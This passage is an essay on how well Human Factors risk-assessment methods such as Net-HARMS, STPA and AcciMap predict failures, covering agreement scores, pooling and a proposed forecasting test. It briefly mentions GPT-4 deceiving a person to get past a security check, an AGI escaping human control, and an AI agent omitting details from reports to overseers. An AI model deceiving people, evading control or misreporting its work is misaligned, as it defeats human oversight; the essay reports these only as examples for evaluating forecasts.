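The hit rate is 20/40, or 50%, and the false alarm rate is 16/160, or 10%. The analyst agrees with the expert on 82% of the possible risks, but mainly because most of them were right to leave out. Researchers therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts. With *H* for hits, *M* for misses, *F* for false alarms and *C* for correct rejections, it is:

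(*H* × *C* − *F* × *M*) / √[(*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)]

A score of +1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship between the two lists. This analyst scores about 0.42. In the studies below, 0.2 counts as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

The score suits a test with a fixed list of options better than a forecast, because when analysts think up risks themselves, nobody knows how many they were right to leave out. If the list had included another 1,000 possibilities that both people rejected, the score would have risen to 0.51, even though the analyst had found no more risks.

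### What the tests found

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, compared broken links, Net-HARMS and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA examines how each control action in a system could be unsafe, for instance by coming too late. It identified the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no significant differences between them. The same team had also found weak to moderate reliability and validity for Net-HARMS in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* (2021).

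Two further studies had mixed results. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) found that STPA did best of four methods on a hypothetical workplace. But only one analyst used each method, so the result may reflect the analyst rather than the method. In healthcare, Salmon's *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice* reports that Net-HARMS had poor validity for both ordinary and emergent risks.

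The most detailed figures come from related methods for explaining accidents after they happen. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) had 30 safety and HFE practitioners analyse the fatal Uber crash in Arizona twice, four weeks apart. The study tested three methods. AcciMap places contributing factors at levels from the people and equipment involved up to government, and links them. STAMP-CAST identifies failures of control and feedback, and AcciNet attaches the factors to a network of tasks. The researchers compared each person's two analyses, then compared ten participants with one another, for a total of 360 comparisons.

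| Method | Hit rate, same analyst | Hit rate, different analysts | Matthews score, same analyst | Matthews score, different analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 56% | 42% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 54% | 57% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 55% | 42% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Typical false alarm rates were only 5% to 9%, partly because of the scoring. AcciMap has eight levels, so someone who put a factor at the same level both times earned one hit and seven correct rejections.

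These results are worse than they look, because the researchers gave participants the list of contributing factors to place and then link or classify. A forecaster also has to think of the failures. Linking was the hardest part. On average, only 36% of the links in a participant's second AcciMap had also been in their first. Most participants had little or no experience with the methods and had an hour for each analysis, so practised analysts might do better. Practitioners also fell short in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, in which Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared analyses made with the same three methods to an expert's.

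### Does pooling help?

Dallat, Salmon and Goode's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Net-HARMS) found that individuals did poorly with the method, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. Paul Salmon has argued that low agreement between analysts can be an advantage, because a manager and a front-line worker each see risks that the other misses. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, however, warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits.

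Both points are right, and the outcome depends on how people combine the lists. Five analysts working independently, each as good as the one in the example, would together list about 39 of the 40 real risks but also about 66 false alarms, and the score would rise only from 0.42 to 0.45. Keeping only the risks that at least two of them listed would leave about 33 real ones and 13 false alarms, for a score of about 0.7. But this would also discard a risk that only the front-line worker was in a position to see. Real analysts share training and blind spots, so they would gain less from pooling than these five.

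Dallat and colleagues also found that experts who reviewed the participants' false alarms thought some might be credible risks. The score may therefore have penalised participants for noticing something that the expert analysis had missed. Two of the study's researchers had written that analysis, so the test mainly showed how closely participants agreed with the method's developers.

### Agreement is not accuracy

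A better test compares a forecast with what later happened. Dallat, Salmon and Goode came closest in *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*, where they compared the risks identified using Net-HARMS with accident data from the same field. They found that the method could identify almost all the risks that featured in the accidents. This is encouraging, but a long enough list of risks will include the causes of almost any accident. The activity they studied was also an established one with an accident record, which designers of a new system don't have.

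There is better evidence that some older HFE methods can predict errors, though on smaller problems. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, by Salmon, Read and colleagues, Neville Stanton cites studies that predicted some of the errors people later made with particular devices. Stanton has also found reasonable agreement between predictions about drivers using in-car technology and their performance in a simulator. Stanton thinks prediction gets easier as the system gets simpler and the question narrower. By that reasoning, failures in a road network run by an AGI would be among the hardest to predict.

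In that 2020 paper, seven researchers disagreed about whether their methods could predict anything at the scale of a whole system. Guy Walker thought almost no existing method could do so for new and fast-changing problems. Gemma Read accepted only broad predictions about the kinds of behaviour that might emerge, and pointed out that a complex system has probably changed by the time anyone finishes modelling it. Salmon thought the methods could identify kinds of behaviour but not when or where they would occur. Stanton, the strictest, said the field should not make predictions if it cannot validate its methods.

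Stanton, Read and Salmon all later co-authored the MILTON forecast, which nobody outside the team has validated. The paper acknowledges this and explains that there are no experts on AGI road managers because nobody is building one. That is a fair reason for not testing the forecast, but it is not evidence that the forecast is correct.

De Winter and Eisma's charge fits the MILTON study well. The study's task network has 15 of the 20 possible links between five tasks, so almost everything does relate to everything. Many of the entries also end in outcomes such as "poor road safety outcomes", which would match almost any bad year. But the charge is too broad to apply to the methods in general, because researchers have tested whether analysts agree and have published disappointing results.

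The lists are easier to defend as prompts for designers. A team that reads "MILTON's plans do not reach its controllers" may build a display of those plans, which would be useful even if the failure was never likely. A long list is reasonable for this purpose because a missed risk could kill people, while a false alarm wastes some time. But someone with a limited budget still has to choose which of 363 risks to deal with first, and the list includes no probabilities to help them.

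### Testing a forecast against real incidents

AI risk management has this difficulty too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI-specific risk standards were written for narrow systems, and that rapid change has left the science without a stable consensus. A fair test of HFE forecasts would therefore be useful outside HFE.

A forecast has to be made before the incidents it is meant to predict. GPT-4 persuaded a person to help it past a security check by claiming to have a vision impairment, and McLean and colleagues treat this as an early sign of the behaviour they describe. But OpenAI had already reported the incident when McLean's team submitted the paper, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

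Researchers could begin with a system about to enter service, such as new ambulance dispatch software. Mining would also be suitable. Lynas and Haight, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, compared four ways of identifying hazards in autonomous haulage, autonomous longwall mining and remotely controlled processing plants. Researchers could return to such sites later and see which method had listed the failures that occurred.

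Several teams would use an HFE method, while others with the same experience and hours would just discuss what could go wrong. Without this comparison, a good result might reflect the analysts' knowledge of ambulances rather than the method. Each team would deposit a dated list of specific failures with probabilities, such as "Within a year, average waits in at least one district will rise by a fifth, and nobody will report it for a month (15%)." People who had not seen the lists would collect the incidents and near misses, then match them to the forecasts.

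One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the result, counting a failure that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. A lower average score is better. The 15% forecast would score (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72 if the waits rose unnoticed and 0.02 if they didn't. An incident that a team had not listed would count as a forecast of 0% and score 1. Teams would then gain nothing by listing hundreds of vague possibilities, because they would have to give each one a probability.

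Good forecasts can also prevent the failures they describe. If the ambulance service reads the list and caps waiting times, the predicted harm to the villages never occurs and the forecast looks like a false alarm. Withholding the list from the service to test the forecast would be unethical, but researchers could count how often the cap overrides the software. Thirty overrides in a year would show that the risk was real.

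Such a test couldn't settle whether an AGI would escape human control, because nobody could wait for that outcome. But it could cover milder failures of the same kind, such as an AI agent that leaves something out of its reports to its human overseers.

For a system that learns, researchers would also need to record which version each incident involved. Suppose the teams' original lists included 60% of the failures in the first three months but only 20% of the failures that occurred a year later. The analysts would then know that their forecast had gone out of date and roughly how often to repeat it.
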